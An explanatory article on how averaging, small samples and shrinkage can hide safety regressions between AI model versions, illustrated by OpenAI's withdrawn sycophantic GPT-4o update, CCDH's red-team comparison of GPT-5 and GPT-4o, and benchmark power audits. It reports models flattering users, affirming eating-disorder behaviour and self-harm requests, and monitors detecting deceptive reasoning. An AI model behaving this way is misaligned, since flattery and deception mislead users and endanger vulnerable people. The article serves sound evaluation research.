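# How averaging, statistical shrinkage and small samples can hide safety regressions in new AI models

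## How two model versions are compared, and how a regression can be missed

A safety regression occurs when a new version of an AI model behaves less safely than the version it replaces, either overall or in one area. Most of the models at issue are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers release new versions several times a year. A new version may be better at refusing to help with fraud but worse at answering someone who is thinking of suicide. Developers test for such changes before release, but a test covers only a sample of the things people might type, and the published result usually condenses that sample further. A real regression in one area can therefore go unnoticed because an average over many areas hides it, the sample is too small to show it, or a statistical model pulls the figure for that area toward the general level.

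### The usual comparison

To compare two versions, a developer assembles a collection of prompts (the texts that a user sends to a model) and sorts them into harm categories, which are areas of unsafe behaviour, such as self-harm or extremism, that the developer scores separately. If testers wrote the prompts to provoke unsafe behaviour, the collection is called a red-team set. Both versions answer the prompts, and a grader, often another language model, marks each response safe or unsafe. The developer then compares the two versions' failure rates. A version's failure rate is the share of prompts to which it gives an unsafe response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says that every major AI laboratory follows this routine.

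OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is a typical example of such a comparison. It is a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model, and it compares a new ChatGPT model with its predecessor on hard conversations from real use. OpenAI chose mainly cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also tested the model without the extra filters that protect users of the finished product. The score is the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's policies, so a score of 0.96 means that 4% of responses broke them.

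Developers do report bad results from these comparisons. Anthropic called the results for Claude Mythos 5.1 "mixed". The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. More often, the conclusion about a category rests on statistical significance. OpenAI's August card describes two models as performing "comparably" when the difference between them is not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that performance on image tests generally improved and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". How reassuring such a finding is depends almost entirely on how many prompts were tested.

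### Chance, and the number of prompts

Suppose the old version would fail on 2% of all possible self-harm prompts. A test with 200 of them would produce about four failures, but could easily produce two or six. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true value. For a failure rate p measured on n independent prompts, it equals √[p(1 − p)/n]. Here that is about one percentage point, half of the failure rate itself.

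A comparison carries the error of both estimates. When the two models answer separate samples of n₁ and n₂ prompts, the standard error of the difference between their failure rates is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Suppose the old version fails on 4 of 200 prompts and the new one on 8 of 200. The failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, and the standard error of that two-point difference is 1.7 points. A difference is statistically significant if it is larger than chance alone would usually produce if the true rates were equal. By convention, "usually" means 95% of the time, counting differences in either direction (the two-sided 5% level). The observed difference must then exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 3.3 points here. Two points is not enough, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference.

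The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from an improvement of 1.3 points to a deterioration of 5.3, so the result does not show that the two versions are equally safe. The new version could be slightly safer than the old one, or it could have more than three times the failure rate. To rule out the second possibility, a developer needs evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin, which is the idea behind non-inferiority testing.

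Whether a test could have found the regression in the first place is a matter of its power, the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference is real. With 200 prompts per model, the power to detect a true doubling from 2% to 4% is about 22%. The developer would miss it nearly four times in five. Analysts usually aim for 80%, and the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts that each model must answer to get there:

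n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the square of their sum is about 7.85. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% therefore requires 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per model. That number is for one harm category, so a developer with ten categories would need about 11,400 prompts and would have to run both models on all of them.

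The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, so small differences take many prompts to detect. Kaur calculated that telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. By the same calculation, eight widely used test sets had between 15% and 59% power to detect that halving. Large differences also take many observations to detect when failures are common. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of models' tendency to flatter their users, had a planned sample of 796 observations per condition to tell 50% from 57%.

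If the number of prompts is already fixed, the formula can instead give the minimum detectable effect, the smallest real difference that the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. With 200 prompts per model and an old failure rate of 2%, the new rate would have to reach about 8% for the test to have 80% power. With 500 prompts per model, it would have to reach 5.3%. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a safety study of language models that operate software tools, reports that it could detect differences of 10 to 13 percentage points with about 252 observations per model and condition. Readers of a system card can seldom work out the minimum detectable effect. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures on leading models, Kaur found only one result for which the developer gave the exact numbers of failures and trials.

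Testing many categories creates a second difficulty. If nothing has changed and a developer runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A developer who doesn't correct for this will see false alarms regularly and may start to dismiss real ones too. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. *Mind the GAP* had 18 planned comparisons, so it required a level of about 0.28% for each. But a stricter threshold reduces statistical power. With ten categories, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,930 prompts per category instead of 1,140.

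### What an average hides

Given these numbers, an evaluator may pool the data from several categories into one estimate. Ten categories of 200 prompts each give a sample of 2,000. But the pooled estimate measures the average failure rate across categories, which can hide a rise in one of them. In an invented example, the old version fails on 2% of prompts in all ten categories. In the new version, the failure rate falls to 1.5% in nine categories but triples to 6% for self-harm. The pooled rate still falls slightly, from 2% to 1.95%.

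| Harm category | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine categories | 4 of 200 (2%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Self-harm | 4 of 200 (2%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| All ten together | 40 of 2,000 (2.00%) | 39 of 2,000 (1.95%) |

The mean falls from 2.00% to 1.95%, so the new version looks slightly safer. Testing a hundred times as many prompts would not help, because the developer would only get a much more precise estimate of the same mean, which would still be an improvement.

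Scoring each category separately reveals the tripling, but this sample is too small to establish that the change is real. The four-point difference is 2.05 standard errors, just past the 5% significance threshold. However, the formulas above use an approximation that becomes less accurate when failures are few. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives a probability of about 7% that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Neither result is close to significant after a correction for ten categories. Even without that correction, detecting an increase from 2% to 6% with 80% power takes about 373 prompts per model.

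*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its models gave safe responses 73.2% of the time on average across ten domains. The six best models each averaged above 83%, yet none of them gave safe responses to more than half of the prompts on privacy and impersonation. While that study compared different models, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared successive versions of one product, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on ability rather than safety. They gave each version 900 questions on graduate-level academic knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction-following, and repeated each question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate dropped by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

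The average score rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on all three sets of questions, by 2.3, 7.3 and 1.9 points, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 5.0%, 6.0% and 8.3% of the questions. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because Xu and Wu's procedure flagged no changes when they shuffled the version labels a thousand times and repeated the whole analysis. However, they chose sets on which the models still answered many questions inconsistently, and the share of worsened questions would probably be smaller on an easier set. Their data also do not show how often safety behaviour changes in this way.

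A developer that scores each harm category separately can still miss a regression if it then applies shrinkage, also called partial pooling. Shrinkage moves each category's estimated failure rate toward the average across categories, and it moves noisier estimates further. This often makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it also makes a category with few prompts and an unusually high failure rate look closer to average than its raw data suggest.

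### Miller's recommendations and the official guidance

These ideas are old in medicine and the social sciences but reached language model evaluation late. The discussion there largely starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Evan Miller, who works at Anthropic, observed that developers commonly print the best score in bold without testing whether the lead is more than noise. He gave an example with two fictional models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought". Dreadnought scores higher on two of three tests and looks like the better model, but once Miller calculates the uncertainty, the only statistically significant difference is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the other test.

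He first recommends that evaluators treat the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and report the standard error and the number of questions with each score.

The simple formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent, and often they are not. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which take account of how closely the scores within a group move together. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one. Red-team sets have a similar weakness, because their authors tend to produce many prompts from a few templates. Kaur expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information as the related ones:

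effective n = n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 1,140 prompts in the earlier example give about as much precision as 335 independent prompts.

Miller's third point works in the evaluator's favour. The sample-size formula above treats the two models' results as unrelated, but both versions normally answer the same prompts, and a prompt that trips up one of them is more likely to trip up the other. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference prompt by prompt. Its standard error is

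SE(paired) = √[ SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ ]

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. If r is 0.5, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 600 prompts instead of 1,140. Miller calls the gain "free", since it requires no additional data. It is free only to someone who holds the individual results. An outsider with two published failure rates cannot compute it.

A model's responses to the same prompt also vary from one attempt to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a response. The verdict on a single response differed from the majority verdict for about 7.5% of prompts. Miller recommends collecting several responses to each question and averaging their scores. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, going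 from one response per question to ten for each model lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Further repeats eventually stop helping, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under study.

Last, Miller asks evaluators to do a power analysis before they run a test, and to consider whether the test is worth running if it cannot detect the difference they are interested in. Under assumptions he calls reasonable, a paired comparison needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points, so he concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000. He was writing about tests of ability that produce a single overall score. In a safety comparison, each harm category would need that many questions, and a three-point rise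 would more than double a failure rate of 2%, to 5%.

Official bodies have since addressed the subject. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft practices for automated tests for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A month later, it announced a technical report on statistical models for evaluation in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, issued a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document recommends that evaluators report standard errors or confidence intervals and, where possible, use power analysis to set the number of test items. It also suggests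 using worst-case statistics instead of the mean when the purpose is to assess risk.

Practice has been slower to change, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes the adoption of such methods as uneven. The international document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It expressly excludes red-team testing, including automated tests of refusals, and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a given way. Comparisons of failure rates between two versions therefore fall largely outside its scope.

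## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing what they said regardless of merit. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short initial explanation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the evidence behind the release decision. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), later added employees' recollections.

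### What changed, and what users saw

In the later stages of training, a model writes responses to prompts and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can also favour agreeable responses.

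Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but testing changes one at a time is a weak check on their combined effect. Suppose five changes each add 0.4 percentage points to a 2% failure rate, together doubling it to 4%. Detecting the doubling takes about 1,140 prompts per model, as calculated earlier, while detecting the first 0.4-point increase takes about 21,000. OpenAI does evaluate the combined model before launch, so catching a combined regression depended largely on what that evaluation covered.

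OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early usage over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Many complaints were about absurd praise. ChatGPT told one user, who had jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", that the plan "has potential". More worryingly, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this behaviour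 could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

### The evidence before release

OpenAI's evidence about the update included offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Each score was an average over the prompts in a set, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. The results "generally looked good", including those on behaviour. But a prompt set can reveal sycophancy only if some of its prompts are likely to elicit flattery and the grader marks flattery down. OpenAI concluded that its sets had not been broad or deep enough to reveal the problem.

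Separate safety evaluations could block a release. They mostly tested how the model responded to malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A model could pass most of these tests and still praise a user's impulsive decision, because a user who wants praise is not asking for forbidden content. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. It reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, and a routine update is not obviously either.

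OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users receive the new version and the developer compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. It looked at aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions and chosen the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to test on users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

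These measures could not distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one, because flattery can raise all of them. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates made this problem worse, since it favoured whichever version pleased people most. Thumbs ratings were used in both the training and the A/B test, so the test was not an independent check on the training. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the update, and the same criticism applies to immediate ratings in an A/B test.

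Finally, experienced model designers at OpenAI talked to the model to judge whether it behaved as intended, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". A tester can follow up on a single odd response and report an impression that no metric covers, without averaging it with other responses. Some of the testers said that the model felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. A member of the team said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users.

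### Averaged away, or never measured?

Averaging may have hidden the harm, as in the earlier example with ten harm categories, or OpenAI may never have measured it. In the first case, OpenAI already had the evidence and only needed to break down its results, but no breakdown would have helped if it had no measure of sycophancy.

The evidence mostly points to a missing measurement. OpenAI says it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, also wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests". The risk was already known. Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, had an entire section against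 sycophancy. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

The speed of the discovery is also evidence that averaging did not hide the problem. Users complained right away, and OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release. This suggests that the flattery was common in ordinary conversations. If OpenAI had been scoring flattery, even a broad average would probably have changed.

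Averaging may still have hidden problems in the A/B test. OpenAI says the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, and its accounts do not break the results down by topic or type of user. Some users may have disliked HH but been outnumbered by those who liked it. The most serious effects, on people in a mental health crisis, were probably too rare to change any average noticeably. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a later OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 10,000 users on each version, that would be about seven people per version. Even with a measure designed to find such signs, a test would need about 33,600 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

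A missing test is a good explanation for why OpenAI overlooked the general flattery, but its published evidence is not enough to determine whether the A/B test contained signs of harm to a vulnerable minority of users.

Adler also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The answer depends partly on the baseline. OpenAI went back to a late-March version, known internally as GG, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT that way. Comparing HH with GG would have revealed only the latest increase in sycophancy. A developer that always compares a model with its immediate predecessor can accept a series of small regressions, none of them statistically significant on its own.

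### How OpenAI weighed the testers' warning

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good evaluations and A/B results. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers' impressions.

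OpenAI had some reason for its decision at the time. An impression is hard to verify, and a company that stopped every update somebody disliked would release very few. OpenAI does not report how often similar warnings had turned out to be false alarms. But the favourable numbers deserved little weight on this question, because flattery could have produced them.

The testers' unease was more informative than the A/B test. Suppose, for illustration, that testers say 60% of sycophantic versions feel off, but only 20% of sound ones. A complaint triples the odds that a version is sycophantic, which raises a 10% probability to 25%. An A/B win that is equally likely for both kinds of version leaves the probability at 25%, however many users took part.

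Before deciding whether to launch or withhold the update, OpenAI could also have written prompts that invite flattery and run the old and new versions on them. This would have let it check the testers' impression with measurements.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it said it would change how it uses feedback, to favour long-term satisfaction.

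### Sycophancy in OpenAI's later system cards

OpenAI published the first figures in August 2025, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It gave the models a fixed set of conversations that resembled real use and could elicit sycophancy, then scored the responses, with lower scores being better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower "thinking" model 0.040. OpenAI also graded a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. The main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

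If we treat the scores as failure rates, a test needs about 160 independent prompts per model to detect the gap between 0.145 and 0.052 with 80% power. Graded scores between 0 and 1 vary no more than yes-or-no results with the same mean, so they would need no more prompts. The card gives no score for HH, so the size of the April regression is unknown, but if it was similar, a few hundred well-chosen prompts would have revealed it.

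The improvement is hard to judge from these figures. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so the model had in effect been trained for this kind of test. The production results are a useful check, but they show only relative changes. A 69% fall could be from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%, and the card does not give the number of responses or a confidence interval.

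Later in August, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and said in a post that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", but it gave no figures. Tom's Guide quoted the post in *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced evaluations for emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and for mental health, which covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI also ran them on the default model of 15 August, which had launched before they existed. That model gave acceptable responses in only 50.7% of the emotional-reliance conversations and 27.3% of the mental-health ones, compared with an average of about 81% across the eleven existing categories. The October version scored 97.6% and 92.6% on the new tests. The August scores were low partly because OpenAI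 chose cases that existing models handled badly, but the older categories could not have revealed how poorly the August model did in these conversations.

OpenAI has since made emotional reliance a regular category in its safety results, but the system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant include no safety score labeled sycophancy. On simulated long conversations, OpenAI reported emotional-reliance scores of 0.945, 0.952 and 0.992 for the Instant versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. These scores are reassuring about dependence, but a model can praise a terrible business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it. OpenAI may well test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders cannot use these cards to track it from one version to the next.

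OpenAI's use of A/B tests has changed more clearly. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes automated monitors that check the model's reasoning in large samples of A/B traffic before release. They detected deception in 1.6% of cases for the thinking model. The April A/B test had no measure like this, which checks for a specific fault rather than user satisfaction.

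Such measurements are still imprecise when the fault is rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) states that its A/B results on sensitive conversations have "wide error bars" because bad responses are extremely rare and the tests are relatively small. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in offline tests. It also did worse in the A/B test, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate further.

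More recently, OpenAI has cited A/B tests as reassurance when offline results are worse. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model regressed on self-harm offline, but that OpenAI "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses" in online experiments. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) makes a similar observation about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. In August 2026, OpenAI also reported that a statistically significant offline regression on self-harm did not appear online. OpenAI does not give the number of conversations or the minimum detectable effect with any of these statements, so readers cannot tell whether the regression was absent in real use or the experiment was too small to find it.

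## Red-team sets of ten to two thousand prompts

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested GPT-5 against GPT-4o, the model it had replaced in ChatGPT. CCDH sent both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 responses (53%) and GPT-4o in 52 (43%). Landymore gives the same counts in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* and calls GPT-5 "demonstrably a step backwards".

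The counts alone are weaker evidence than that. The gap is 9.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.4 points if we treat the two sets of responses as independent. Two models with identical true failure rates would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time (p ≈ 0.15). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point improvement to a 22-point deterioration.

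A test of this size reliably detects only large changes. With 120 prompts per model and an old failure rate of 43%, the new rate would have to reach about 61%, a rise of 18 points, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If GPT-5's true failure rate was nine points higher, CCDH had about a 30% chance of getting a significant result and would have needed about 460 prompts per model to raise that to 80%. The best estimate from the counts is still that GPT-5 was worse, but its true failure rate could have been about the same as the old model's.

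Quinn reports that CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Even ten prompts per model would be enough to establish a difference of 90 points. It is less clear what this means for safety, because an offer to continue could lead to more dangerous detail or to a helpline.

### What the prompt-by-prompt results would add

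Both models answered the same prompts, so CCDH's data allow a paired comparison. The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test. It excludes prompts on which both models failed or both behaved safely, because these do not help tell the models apart, and checks whether the remaining prompts split more unevenly than coin tosses would.

GPT-5 had 11 more harmful responses than GPT-4o, so there must be 11 more prompts on which only GPT-5 failed than prompts on which only GPT-4o failed. The totals don't determine either number, so the table shows some of the possible pairs, with the exact two-sided p-value for each.

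| Only GPT-5 failed | Only GPT-4o failed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.04 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 36 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 63 | 52 | 0.35 |

The same published totals could therefore be compatible with very strong evidence of a regression or with almost none. The result is significant at the 5% level if the models differed on 25 prompts or fewer. They would differ on about 60 if their responses were unrelated, and on about 31 if the responses had a correlation of 0.5, which falls just short of significance.

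Landymore lists several prompts on which GPT-5 complied and GPT-4o refused, including requests for a fictional suicide note to parents and for common methods of self-harm. These all belong in the first column. Neither article gives the number in the second column, which is also needed to judge the regression.

OpenAI told the Guardian, in a statement that Landymore quotes, that the study "does not reflect the latest improvements made to ChatGPT in early October". It also said that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API, the interface for software developers, and not through the ChatGPT app, which has additional safeguards. Using the API limits what the test can show about the app, but a comparison of the underlying models would still be fair if CCDH accessed both in the same way.

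The first objection is based on OpenAI's 3 October update to GPT-5. OpenAI says it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It also reports higher safety scores for the new version on attacks designed to get around refusals, in all four categories shown. On violence, for example, the score rose from 0.942 to 0.968. However, these figures compare two versions of GPT-5. They may show that OpenAI made GPT-5 safer after its August launch, but not whether the launch version was less safe than GPT-4o.

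### A ten-prompt probe that found a false decline

CCDH's test was too small to establish a regression that may well have been real, but a small test can also suggest a regression that isn't there. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, on its own solutions to mathematics problems. One training method kept only solutions that reached the correct answer, and another kept those that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts. The researchers also measured refusals before, during and after training, because earlier research had suggested that such self-training makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

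The first probe had ten prompts, so the 10-percentage-point drop in the refusal rate was equivalent to one prompt changing from refused to answered. The drop seemed to confirm the earlier reports, but the rate also moved up and down between training stages instead of declining steadily, which is typical of noise.

They then wrote 50 prompts on subjects including fraud, violence, self-harm and hate, and collected four responses to each, for 200 responses at each stage of training. They ran this larger probe three times on the same saved models, so only the sampling of responses could have caused the results to differ. The refusal rate changed by −5.0, −1.0 and −0.5 points for the first training method, and by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points for the second. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −19.6 to −3.4, but the other two runs did not reproduce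 it. A team that ran the probe only once could have published either a safety regression or no finding.

Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, the minimum detectable effect of the larger probe, and explicitly decline to say that self-training did no damage. Even the 11-point bound is slightly too strong, because a test with 80% power misses a change of exactly that size one time in five.

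### Why 200 responses can be worth 71

Repeated responses to one prompt are related, just like prompts written from one template, so the larger probe's effective sample size was well below 200. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. Xu and colleagues measured a design effect of 1.8 to 2.8, so their 200 responses were equivalent to between 71 and 111 independent ones. The standard error of the change in refusals was 4.4 to 5.7 points, while ignoring the grouping would have given 3.2 to 3.5.

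With four responses per prompt, a design effect of 1.8 to 2.8 implies a correlation of about 0.27 to 0.6 between responses to the same prompt. The table applies these correlations to three ways of collecting 200 responses.

| Design | Effective sample size, correlation 0.27 | Effective sample size, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, one response each | 200 | 200 |
| 50 prompts, four responses each | 111 | 71 |
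| 10 prompts, 20 responses each | 33 | 16 |

Under the same formula, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ as the number of responses per prompt grows, where k is the number of prompts and ρ is the correlation. Ten prompts with a correlation of 0.6 can therefore never provide more information than about 17 independent responses, however many times each prompt is sampled. Xu and colleagues would need roughly 240 prompts to detect a change of 5 points instead of 11, because the required number grows with the square of the ratio between the two changes.

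A large number of responses can therefore make a result look more precise than it is. CCDH's earlier report, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), found that 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses were harmful. Those responses came from 60 prompts, written for three simulated 13-year-olds and each repeated 20 times. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt was in the same range as in *Phantom Gains*, the 1,200 responses gave only about as much information as 100 to 200 independent ones. That is enough to show that harmful responses were common, but it would be a weak basis for comparing two versions of the model.

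Developers' own reports sometimes leave the unit of analysis unclear. Kaur examines a figure from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. For four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The estimated failure rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response. That rate matters more to users, because they receive individual responses. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses failed.

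### The power of eight public test suites

The eight public test suites in Kaur's audit have the same problem, though all are larger than CCDH's test. Kaur estimated their power by simulating 8,000 tests for each combination of suite size and failure rate, at a one-sided 5% significance level. A one-sided test is a test for change in only one direction, which makes a significant result in that direction easier to reach.

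| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or the 4,670 mentioned earlier with a two-sided test. Since the formula treats the two models alike, the same numbers apply to a regression from 0.5% to 1%. A doubling from 1% to 2% is easier to detect, but still takes about 1,820 prompts per model with a one-sided test. AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most cited collections of harmful requests, are too small for that as well.

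Kaur acknowledges two simplifications behind these power figures. First, Kaur applied a 1% failure rate, taken from sparse published estimates, to every suite. At 8%, half of the suites have adequate power to detect a halving. Second, the suites do not all measure unsafe behaviour. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. SafetyBench, which has by far the highest power in the table, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so it does not test whether a model will help with a harmful request. The 2,100 questions are a Chinese subset from which the makers had removed items with highly sensitive keywords. The audit is better read as a calculation of what tests of various sizes can detect than as a ranking of the suites.

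### What zero failures can establish

Many safety tests end with no failures at all. Such a clean result does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does put an upper limit on it. If the true rate is p, the probability of n safe responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

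Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised it for medicine in 1983. Zero failures in 520 prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. Zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%, or one in 701. The approximation is crude for ten prompts with no failures, where the exact limit is 26%.

Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test with no failures. The table gives these probabilities of a false all-clear.

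| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

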